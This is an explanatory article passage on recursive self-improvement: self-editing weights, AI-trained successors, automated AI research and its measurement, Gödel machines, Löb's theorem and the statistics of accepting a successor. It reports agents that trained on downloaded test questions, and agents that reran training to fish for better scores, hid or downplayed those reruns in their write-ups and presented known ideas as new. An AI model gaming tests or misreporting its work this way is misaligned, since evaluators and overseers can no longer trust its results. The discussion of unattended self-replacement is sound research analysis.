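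The model showed little understanding of its edits. When the list was in layer order, 62% of its valid edits went to layer 0, at the top, but when the list was in random order, the edits were spread across all the layers. It said the edit that led to a GSM8K score of 61.0% undid a mistaken multiplication, but the edit multiplied by the same number again. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11."

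For comparison, a program proposed random edits, and the outer program decided which to keep by the same rules. On GSM8K, the best random result was 32.8%, against 31.9% for the model's own edits. On MATH-500, the model reached 17.3%, while the random program found no improvement with the same number of tries and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's edits were somewhat better than random ones on MATH-500 and no better on GSM8K. These runs used the list in random order. Ling and colleagues did not try random edits with the ordered list, which produced the highest scores, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 62.2% came from the model's edits.

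Random changes can help here because the original model fails to finish about 90% of its answers, and almost any change that stops the repetition raises the score. But in a separate test of 352 single random edits on GSM8K problems, 24 improved accuracy by more than the usual variation between runs, 78 reduced it by more than that, and the other 250 had no clear effect.

The outer program also kept harmful edits. With the shuffled list, it tested each edit on two batches of 32 problems and accepted a total gain of a single answer, provided neither batch got worse. In more than 40% of the rounds in which it kept an edit, accuracy on separate problems fell. With the ordered list it used batches of 128 and required a gain of at least three answers, but about a third of such rounds on competition mathematics still made the model worse. (How many problems a reliable comparison needs is a question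 for the testing step.)

### Do the gains add up?

Recursive self-improvement requires later changes to build on earlier ones. Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The three edits that the model submitted had rising scores, but three separate attempts would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

In Ling and colleagues' experiment, the edits did build on one another. After several rounds, the researchers let the most successful models continue. One model's GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 62.2% in eight more rounds. Most of these later gains came soon after the researchers switched to the ordered list, when the model found the useful numbers in layer 0. The runs chosen in advance did much worse. On GSM8K, they gained little after the first four of these rounds. On MATH-500, one gained three points over eight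 rounds, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

Zhang and Li ran a similar loop on a much more capable model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each and analyzes its right and wrong answers. Eight separate sessions of the same model then each write one edit, often one that weakens a direction. The framework tests all eight edits on 500 hidden problems and merges the one with the largest gain into the weights. If no edit improves on the current model, the weights stay as they are. The edited model then writes the next edits. The loop ran on eight GPUs, seven of which served the model.

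The table shows five generations. Each of the 500 hidden problems has four answers, so a gain of one point is 20 more correct answers out of 2,000.

| Generation | Gain on the hidden problems | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 points | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 points | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 points | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 points | 14 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

Four of the five generations produced an improvement by this measure, and accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. But the edit to keep was chosen by its score on these same problems. The highest-scoring of eight edits will often look better than it is, and two more correct answers out of 2,000 could easily be chance. On another 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 1.45 points instead of 2.50. Zhang and Li give this score only for the first and last models, so it does not show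 which generations really improved the model.

These gains are too irregular for a reliable estimate of the gain ratio k. If they had started at 1.20 and shrunk steadily, with their sum approaching the same total of 2.50, k would be about 0.5, well below the level at which improvement sustains itself.

Repeated fine-tuning gives similarly mixed results. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion weights for ten rounds. Their success rates rose unevenly on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments where an agent carries out tasks, but barely changed on SearchQA, a question-answering task. The paper suggests that repeated training helps only when the model still has something to learn from the task.

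### Does the model get better at editing?

Zhang and Li say that the editor improves together with the model, but they report no run in which the original model writes every edit. Later editors also had the results of all earlier attempts and the best programs from previous generations. Even if their edits had been clearly better, these records could have caused the improvement instead of the changed weights.

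Ling and colleagues did make this comparison, using a set of runs in which the original model proposed every edit and the changes applied only to the copy that answered the problems. On average, these runs performed about as well as runs in which the editor changed too, so the researchers concluded that the model had not become a better editor.

With harnesses, by contrast, the rewriting part of a hyperagent did get better at producing improvements. SEAL also became better at writing training text, but only because researchers had set up a training program for that purpose. For direct editing, the evidence against such improvement comes from one very small model whose proposals were hardly better than random. A model that can measure its own faults and test its edits, as Qwen3.5-27B did, might benefit more from its own improvements, but neither study of 27-billion-weight models included the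 comparison needed to test this.

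## Training a new model to take over

Fine-tuning and direct editing both start from an existing set of weights. A system could also train its successor from random weights, which would not require access to its own weights. Even a closed model such as Claude could attempt this, but it would need most of what an AI company has: enormous amounts of text, the results of earlier experiments, and thousands of chips that it could run for months without anyone shutting them off.

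### The stages

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how companies build AI. They build a large computer, use it to train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), and then bring out the model's abilities with further training. Once the computer exists, the work has roughly five stages, and each needs something that a model answering questions does not have:

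1. Collect the data. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B, one of its smallest models, on about 36 trillion tokens of general text, reasoning and long documents. As Hintze points out, a model does not store its training text word for word, so it could not supply the text from memory.
2. Design the model. Someone has to choose the number and size of the layers, the mix of data and the settings of the optimiser. Good choices depend on the results of many earlier runs, which companies mostly keep secret.
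3. Make trial runs. Researchers train small models to find out which changes help. This takes GPUs, and also some way to tell whether a gain on a small model will survive on a large one.
4. Carry out the main training run. Thousands of GPUs work on one model for weeks or months, and someone has to watch for crashes and bad settings.
5. Train the result further with feedback. In reinforcement learning, the new model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes a large supply of problems and a scoring method that the model cannot fool.

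Training a model also needs far more memory than running it. A common setup stores 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser uses. For Qwen3.5-27B this comes to 432 gigabytes, compared with 54 to run it. A machine with one H200 can therefore run the model but cannot train it in this way.

### What the main run costs

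Developers measure a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A good estimate is

FLOP = 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating the gradient takes about four more, because the program has to work out how the error depends on each weight and on each layer's outputs. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, as Hunyuan-A13B does, only those weights count.

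Training Qwen3-0.6B takes about 6 × 0.6 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). An accelerator (a chip for this kind of arithmetic, such as the H200) can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second under ideal conditions, and a well-run training program might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, a single accelerator would need about ten years.

The table extends the calculation to larger runs. The rents use Hintze's figure of $100 to $200 for an H200 for two days.

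| Training run | FLOP | Time on 1 accelerator | Time on 10,000 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10 years | 9 hours | $190,000 to $380,000 |
| 27 billion weights, 36 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 460 years | 17 days | $8 to $17 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years | 290 days | $140 to $290 million |

These figures rule out training a successor from scratch on one rented machine. Even a model much weaker than the Qwen3.5-27B running there would take a decade to train. By the same calculation, a company with a data centre would need hours, days or months.

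The last row may be too high for a current frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about a month on 100,000 accelerators.

The final run is only part of the cost, though. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. At Hintze's prices, 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than $300 million, so most of the money probably goes on trial runs, failed attempts, data and staff. A system that trained its own successor would save on staff but still have to pay for the experiments.

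Training costs are falling, and Hintze expects that cheaper hardware and better algorithms may eventually let amateurs do such training. The Qwen3-0.6B run would have to become about 120 times cheaper to fit into one month on one accelerator. That would take a little over two years if costs fell tenfold a year, and more than four if they fell threefold. But the companies benefit from the same savings, and a successor has to beat the model it replaces, which will have improved by then. Falling costs make it easier to reproduce last year's model, but whether they make it easier to improve on the current one depends on what else the system can find to change.

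### How much the later training adds

A system that has its own pretrained weights may not need to repeat the main run. Kaplan's disclosure came in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that AI companies agree on a speed limit based on pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −ln p on text the model had not seen in training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

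According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test text, GPT-4 about 0.91, and its latest models are below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models typically gave to the text that actually came next rose from 37% to about 45%. With that small change, models went from fluent chatbots to having what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A system that trained a successor might therefore be able to forecast its loss, but would have to finish training it to find out what it could do.

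Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while the pretraining loss stays the same. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
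| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of text in the table, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller effect of the same kind, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. So the last stage of training alone can produce a clearly better successor. This stage may still require a lot of compute, since the model has to generate all the attempts used for training, and Kaplan's comparison does not give the amount.

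AI agents already do some of this work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on its own, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card, the safety document that accompanied the models, does not mention Sol's role. OpenAI's staff chose the task and decided whether the result was good enough. Sol was also not training its own replacement, since Luna is the weaker model.

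Independent measurements from earlier in the year are less impressive. *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a benchmark in which agents take small pretrained models and train them further. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models. The gap was closing quickly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9% in September 2025. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them, which shows that a high score from an automatic judge does not always mean a good model.

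### A small model teaches another

A predecessor can contribute something else to the training of its successor, namely what it has learned. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B as the parent:

1. The parent writes texts of up to 1,024 tokens, each starting from nothing.
2. A program creates a child with the same layout as the parent and random weights.
3. At every position in the texts, the parent assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the child's probabilities towards the parent's.

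The third step gives the child more information per token than ordinary text. After "The capital of France is", a book shows only the word its author chose, while the parent's probabilities also show which other continuations are reasonable and how likely each is. The child also trained occasionally on the program that runs the whole procedure, so that it could write the program out for a child of its own.

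Hintze trained child models on up to two billion tokens. Generating the texts and training the child on them took about two days on an H200, or three on a consumer graphics card. By the formula above, training the child needed only about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five hours on the H200. Most of the remaining time was probably spent generating the texts, because a model has to produce them one token at a time.

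He measured the result as the share of the parent's advantage over guessing that the child had acquired:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

The largest child model recovered about one third of its parent's above-chance score, averaged over seven benchmarks. For example, on a test with four possible answers per question, where chance is 25%, a child scoring 35% would recover one third of the above-chance score of a parent scoring 55%. The child's result is good for training on two billion tokens, since the parent had learned from 18,000 times as many.

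More training would help, but Hintze cannot tell how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, with an uncertainty of 0.09, but a straight line fits the data equally well. Training on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, too long for him to breed a population of such models. The losses are systematic. The child kept more of the facts that the parent was most confident about, and agreed with the parent less on text unlike the parent's own writing. Each further generation would probably lose more of what is rare. One child, trained on 800 million tokens, wrote out a working program that trained a grandchild, but Hintze did not measure how well the grandchild kept the original parent's knowledge.

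The parent model, Qwen3-0.6B, could not have started this process by itself because it is too small to write the program. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program, and Hintze fine-tuned the parent to reproduce it. Hintze also chose the problem, and the result was evaluated on standard benchmarks.

The main limitation is that the training rewards the child model for matching its parent, so even a perfect run with a larger budget would only produce a model as good as the parent. Training a better model would require new text, scored attempts at hard problems, or a better design or training method.

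### Research with an automatic score

Finding such improvements is research, and AI agents work best when a program can score every attempt. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, reduces this research to a short loop. According to Kirgis and colleagues, an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, an automatic test measures the resulting loss or efficiency, and the loop repeats for many trials. Karpathy set the problem by choosing what to measure, but he doesn't have to evaluate the trials himself.

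This covers the design and trial-run stages for a very small model. The agent doing the research is training a separate model, so a discovery would improve the agent only if somebody used it to train the agent's successor and it still worked at the successor's larger size.

Prime Intellect ran a larger search of this kind on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Kirgis and colleagues note that, by the company's account, its agents beat the human baseline. For a later experiment, Prime Intellect cut off internet access because earlier agents had paid too much attention to changes other people had already proposed. The newer models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled ones in the published literature. However, a system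 does not need original ideas to build a better successor if there are known ones that haven't been used yet.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, describes a more ambitious project. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem from AI safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A system that trains a more capable successor faces this problem because it has to correct answers it could not have produced.

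The experiment measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers could be recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000 in computing costs. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

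However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The time comparison also favors the agents, since two researchers together work perhaps 80 to 100 hours in a week. More importantly, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, which is why the trial runs for a frontier model are so expensive.

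### Inventing a method

In a harder test, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to make a discovery of the kind that a human team had recently made. The agents had to invent a method for the later stage of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

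Epoch AI chose the problem and the measure of success, and its researchers checked the agents' work by hand. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, and excluding gains from outside the task's rules, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

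The agents' own write-ups made their results look better than they were. When they were stuck, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, even though the method hasn't improved. The records show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely. Both also presented known ideas as new. Such reporting is a serious weakness in a system working alone, because the system would plan its next experiments based on these reports.

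Knowing the published method did not enable any of the models to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short too, in a separate experiment where it received the full text of the paper. Carrying out an idea well enough to get its full benefit was therefore a second obstacle, in addition to coming up with it.

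### Questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research in which success is harder to define. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One paper is about how language models take on different personas and how far people can control this. The other is about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data that a certain type of prediction model can handle. The people who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hints about promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

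The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPUs for experiments, and access to the open web. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing. The researchers had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most of those who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable version of the papers.

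The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that type could work. Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

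A separate session, which could see only the finished paper, rejected every draft the agents wrote over some fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If such reviews are reliable, a developer could use them to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

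Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures. Both models predate autumn 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

An agent can also choose its own research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave a coding agent only one or two sentences to set the area, plus general instructions on how to proceed. The agent then formed its own questions and produced five papers without further research input, though the quality of the questions was the weak point. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but too weak for a main conference and low in novelty. Nobody compared the reviewers'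 standards with human decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the papers would have fared with human reviewers.

How much these failures matter depends on what kind of research a better model requires. Anthropic argues in its June article that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the basic design of today's language models, come years apart. It says that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is good at this work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Epoch AI's test is some evidence against Anthropic's argument, because applying a published training method is incremental work and the models still fell short. However, each model had only 3,000 GPU-hours, and a company can allow many more failed attempts.

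### How much of the work AI does at the companies

Evidence from inside the companies covers real model development, but the companies did most of the measuring themselves. According to Anthropic's June article, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase by May 2026. Some of this work keeps training runs going. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. However, the engineer had chosen the problem, and it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed.

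Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This suggests that newer models have better judgement than older ones, if the Claude judge is reliable. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

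In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's work on AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude at level 4 can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

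People therefore still set the direction of the 26% and supervised the results. Claude rated its own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents, messages and work records from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude rated the level of AI involvement. This method could miss human contributions that left no written trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers decided what to try. Such errors could not easily explain a rise as large as the one since February, but the exact percentage is less certain.

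OpenAI's figures show how uneven the progress is across the stages of training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete tasks on their own:

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |
| Research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% (23% in March) |
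| Research tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% (13% in March) |

The last two rows are for October. An agent that succeeds in launching a run about one time in three is useful to a researcher who can step in when it fails. A system working alone would have to notice the failure and recover from it, and a badly configured run can waste weeks of computing time. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents did more in every phase between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

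The only assessment here by outsiders with extensive access is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

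Doubling the pace with people still in charge is different from having a system train its own successor, but it shows that AI assistance already affects how soon the next model arrives. The estimate is hard to evaluate from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

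## Showing that the successor is better

Editing a harness, changing weights and training a new model all produce bad versions as well as good ones. At an AI company, people look at the test results and decide whether the new version should replace the old one. An unattended system needs an acceptance rule, a fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting the new version.

If the rule rejects a better version, the system only wastes some work, but a worse version that is accepted does the job from then on and may also make the next change. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness got worse round after round in this way in Xu's loop, which never compared scores. A comparison doesn't help if it can't detect the damage. The 9-billion-weight model that reduced its own accuracy to zero had tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, where its accuracy could not fall.

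Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways for a system to find improvements. It can search for new code along with a proof that the code is better, or it can design a replacement and test it.

### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is based on proof. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. One part of the program, the solver, does useful work. Another part, the searcher, runs alongside it and looks for ways to rewrite the whole program, including itself.

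The searcher starts from a list of axioms, which cover:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what its designers know about the machine's surroundings
- the text of the initial program (a program can contain its own description, as quines show)
- the utility function u, which measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect in its remaining lifetime, with the cost of computing time included

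From these axioms, the searcher has to prove a statement of this form about a candidate program:

u(switch to the candidate now) > u(keep the current program and continue searching)

Once it has a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything.

The right-hand side includes whatever the searcher might find later, so the statement would be false if waiting for a better candidate were worth more than switching now. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this: if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for another one. He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that it is the best choice by the machine's own axioms and utility function, given the searcher it started with. The new program may still not be the best one possible. The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and therefore never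 changes.

Some proofs would be easy. To show that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth a moment's interruption, the machine only has to determine which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

The first rewrite could replace the searcher with a careless one that makes destructive changes later. Schmidhuber discusses this worry on the website Serious Science. He answers that the utility function counts everything that happens after the switch, so a proof that the first change is useful already covers the later changes.

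### Why nobody has fully built one

Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, was working on an implementation in 2013. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he said he had solved how to let a program inspect and change itself while running, and that his system gave it about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. He was still working on how to describe the system's own rules inside a program that it runs, and did not know how well theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover.

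According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), self-improving systems were not feasible to implement until capable language-model agents arrived. Systems built on such agents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests rather than proofs to judge whether a successor is better.

One obstacle is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. With 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets a 10⁻²⁰ share of the total time. Even if this program needed only one step, the whole search could take 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that his search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but here that factor is 10²⁰. A language model could propose likely proofs directly, so this obstacle may be the easier one to remove.

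The axioms are a bigger problem. To prove that a new tool will help a coding agent, the searcher needs axioms about how the model will use the tool and what tasks people will give it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which the answer follows. If the axioms are wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, even a machine with unlimited time would have to pass over some real improvements because its axioms are too weak to prove that they are improvements.

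### Rice's theorem and its limits

By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Whether a successor answers at least as well as its predecessor is such a question. Consider this successor:

```python
def successor(question):
    run(program)
    return old_version(question)
```

The successor gives the same answers as the old version if `program` eventually stops, and never answers if `program` runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether a successor matches the old version could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

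Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but an acceptance rule does not need one. It can reject any successor it cannot verify, and the system can write successors in a form that is easy to verify. CompCert's proof, for example, covers one particular compiler, which the theorem allows. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinite families of inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

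A language model is certain to stop if the software limits the number of tokens, because each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. But there are too many possible inputs to check each one. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Most useful requests also have no formal definition of a good answer.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose that a system reasons in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof. Its successor will also use T, and will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The predecessor wants to approve the successor without checking every action in advance, so for each action it has to prove this in T:

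If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only for actions that it can already prove safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. If T could prove the sentence for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

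The predecessor could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for a Gödel machine to justify replacing its proof searcher. The machine would normally infer that the new searcher's later rewrites will be useful because the new searcher will have proved them useful. But it can't in general infer that a statement is true because it can be proved from the machine's own axioms.

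In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents that approve successors much like themselves "tiling" agents, after a repeating pattern of tiles. They found technical ways around the obstacle, but say these only partly solve the puzzles behind it. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), their constructions give an endless sequence of agents, each able to justify starting the next, whose power to prove things never falls below a level fixed at the outset. Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and presents two that do not.

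Too much trust causes a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point may put it off because its future self can do it. The future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

An agent can also accept a high probability, rather than a proof, that its successor is better. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so a system that needs only a 99% chance that its successor is better does not face the obstacle. But the risk adds up over many replacements. If each replacement independently has a 99% chance of being an improvement, the chance that 100 in a row are all improvements is 37%. It rises to 90% if each has a 99.9% chance.

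The two theorems limit how certain a system can be that its successor is better, but they don't prevent it from replacing itself. A system that relies on tests already accepts some uncertainty.

### How many problems a test needs

Suppose that a system answers about 60% of problems correctly. It tries the old version on one set of 490 problems and the new version on another. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the two scores, is

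√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 490) = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. A real gain of 1 point would disappear in the noise. A common rule is to accept a change only if the measured gain is at least two standard errors. For a gain of 1 point to reach this level, the standard error has to fall to half a point, which takes 0.48 / 0.005² = 19,200 problems for each version. Even then, the new version would pass only about half the time, because the measured gain is below the true gain as often as above it. To pass 80% of the time, it would need about 39,000.

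Both versions can answer the same problems instead, so that neither gets an easier set. Fan and colleagues also used the same random seeds for both. Let dᵢ be the new version's share of right answers on problem i minus the old version's share. If the old version is right in four of eight attempts and the new one in six, dᵢ is 0.25. With m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

gain = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

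standard error = √( sum of (dᵢ − gain)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Problems on which the versions do equally well add almost nothing to the sum, so with one attempt per problem, the standard error depends mainly on how many answers change between right and wrong. The table assumes a true gain of 1 point.

| Share of answers that change | Standard error with 490 problems | Problems needed for a standard error of 0.5 points |
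|---|---|---|
| 48% (no better than separate sets) | 3.1 points | 19,200 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4,000 |
| 2% | 0.6 points | 800 |

Pairing is most useful for small edits, which leave most answers unchanged. It helps less with a newly trained model, whose answers may differ from its predecessor's on many problems.

Fan and colleagues also had each version answer every problem eight times, which averages out some of the randomness in the answers. This let them show with only 490 problems that the early edit's increase in accuracy, from 57.2% to 58.3%, was statistically significant.

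### The best of many is worse than it looks

An unattended system can try hundreds of changes, and some of them will look good by luck. If a useless edit has a 2.3% chance of passing the two-standard-error rule, the chance that at least one of 100 useless edits passes is 90%.

Picking the highest score makes this worse. Suppose a system produces variants that all have the same true accuracy as the original, 60%, and tests each on its own set of 490 problems. The standard error of each score is 2.2 percentage points.

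| Number of variants | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 8 | 63.1% |
| 20 | 64.1% |
| 100 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 67.2% |

The system would report a gain of several points when nothing had improved. *Embedded Agency* explains this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, with a basketball team chosen by height. Taller players are generally better, but the tallest are usually worse than their height suggests.

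The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests reduced this effect on SWE-bench. Agents that solved over 40% of 60 tasks and ranked among the top two attempted 140 more. About 40 of the new agents reached the 60-task test. If each had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would have been about 14 points too high by chance. Including the 140 additional tasks would reduce that error to about 4 points, far too little to explain the rise from 20% to 50%.

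On Polyglot, the search had no such final stage. The best agent gained 24 points on the tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Luck may explain the difference, or the agent may have adapted to the search tasks.

Retesting the leading candidates on fresh problems removes most of the bias. Ling and colleagues did this with their random edits, rescoring the best eight for each benchmark on 512 further questions before choosing a winner. Their main loop, which accepted edits after small tests, kept many harmful ones.

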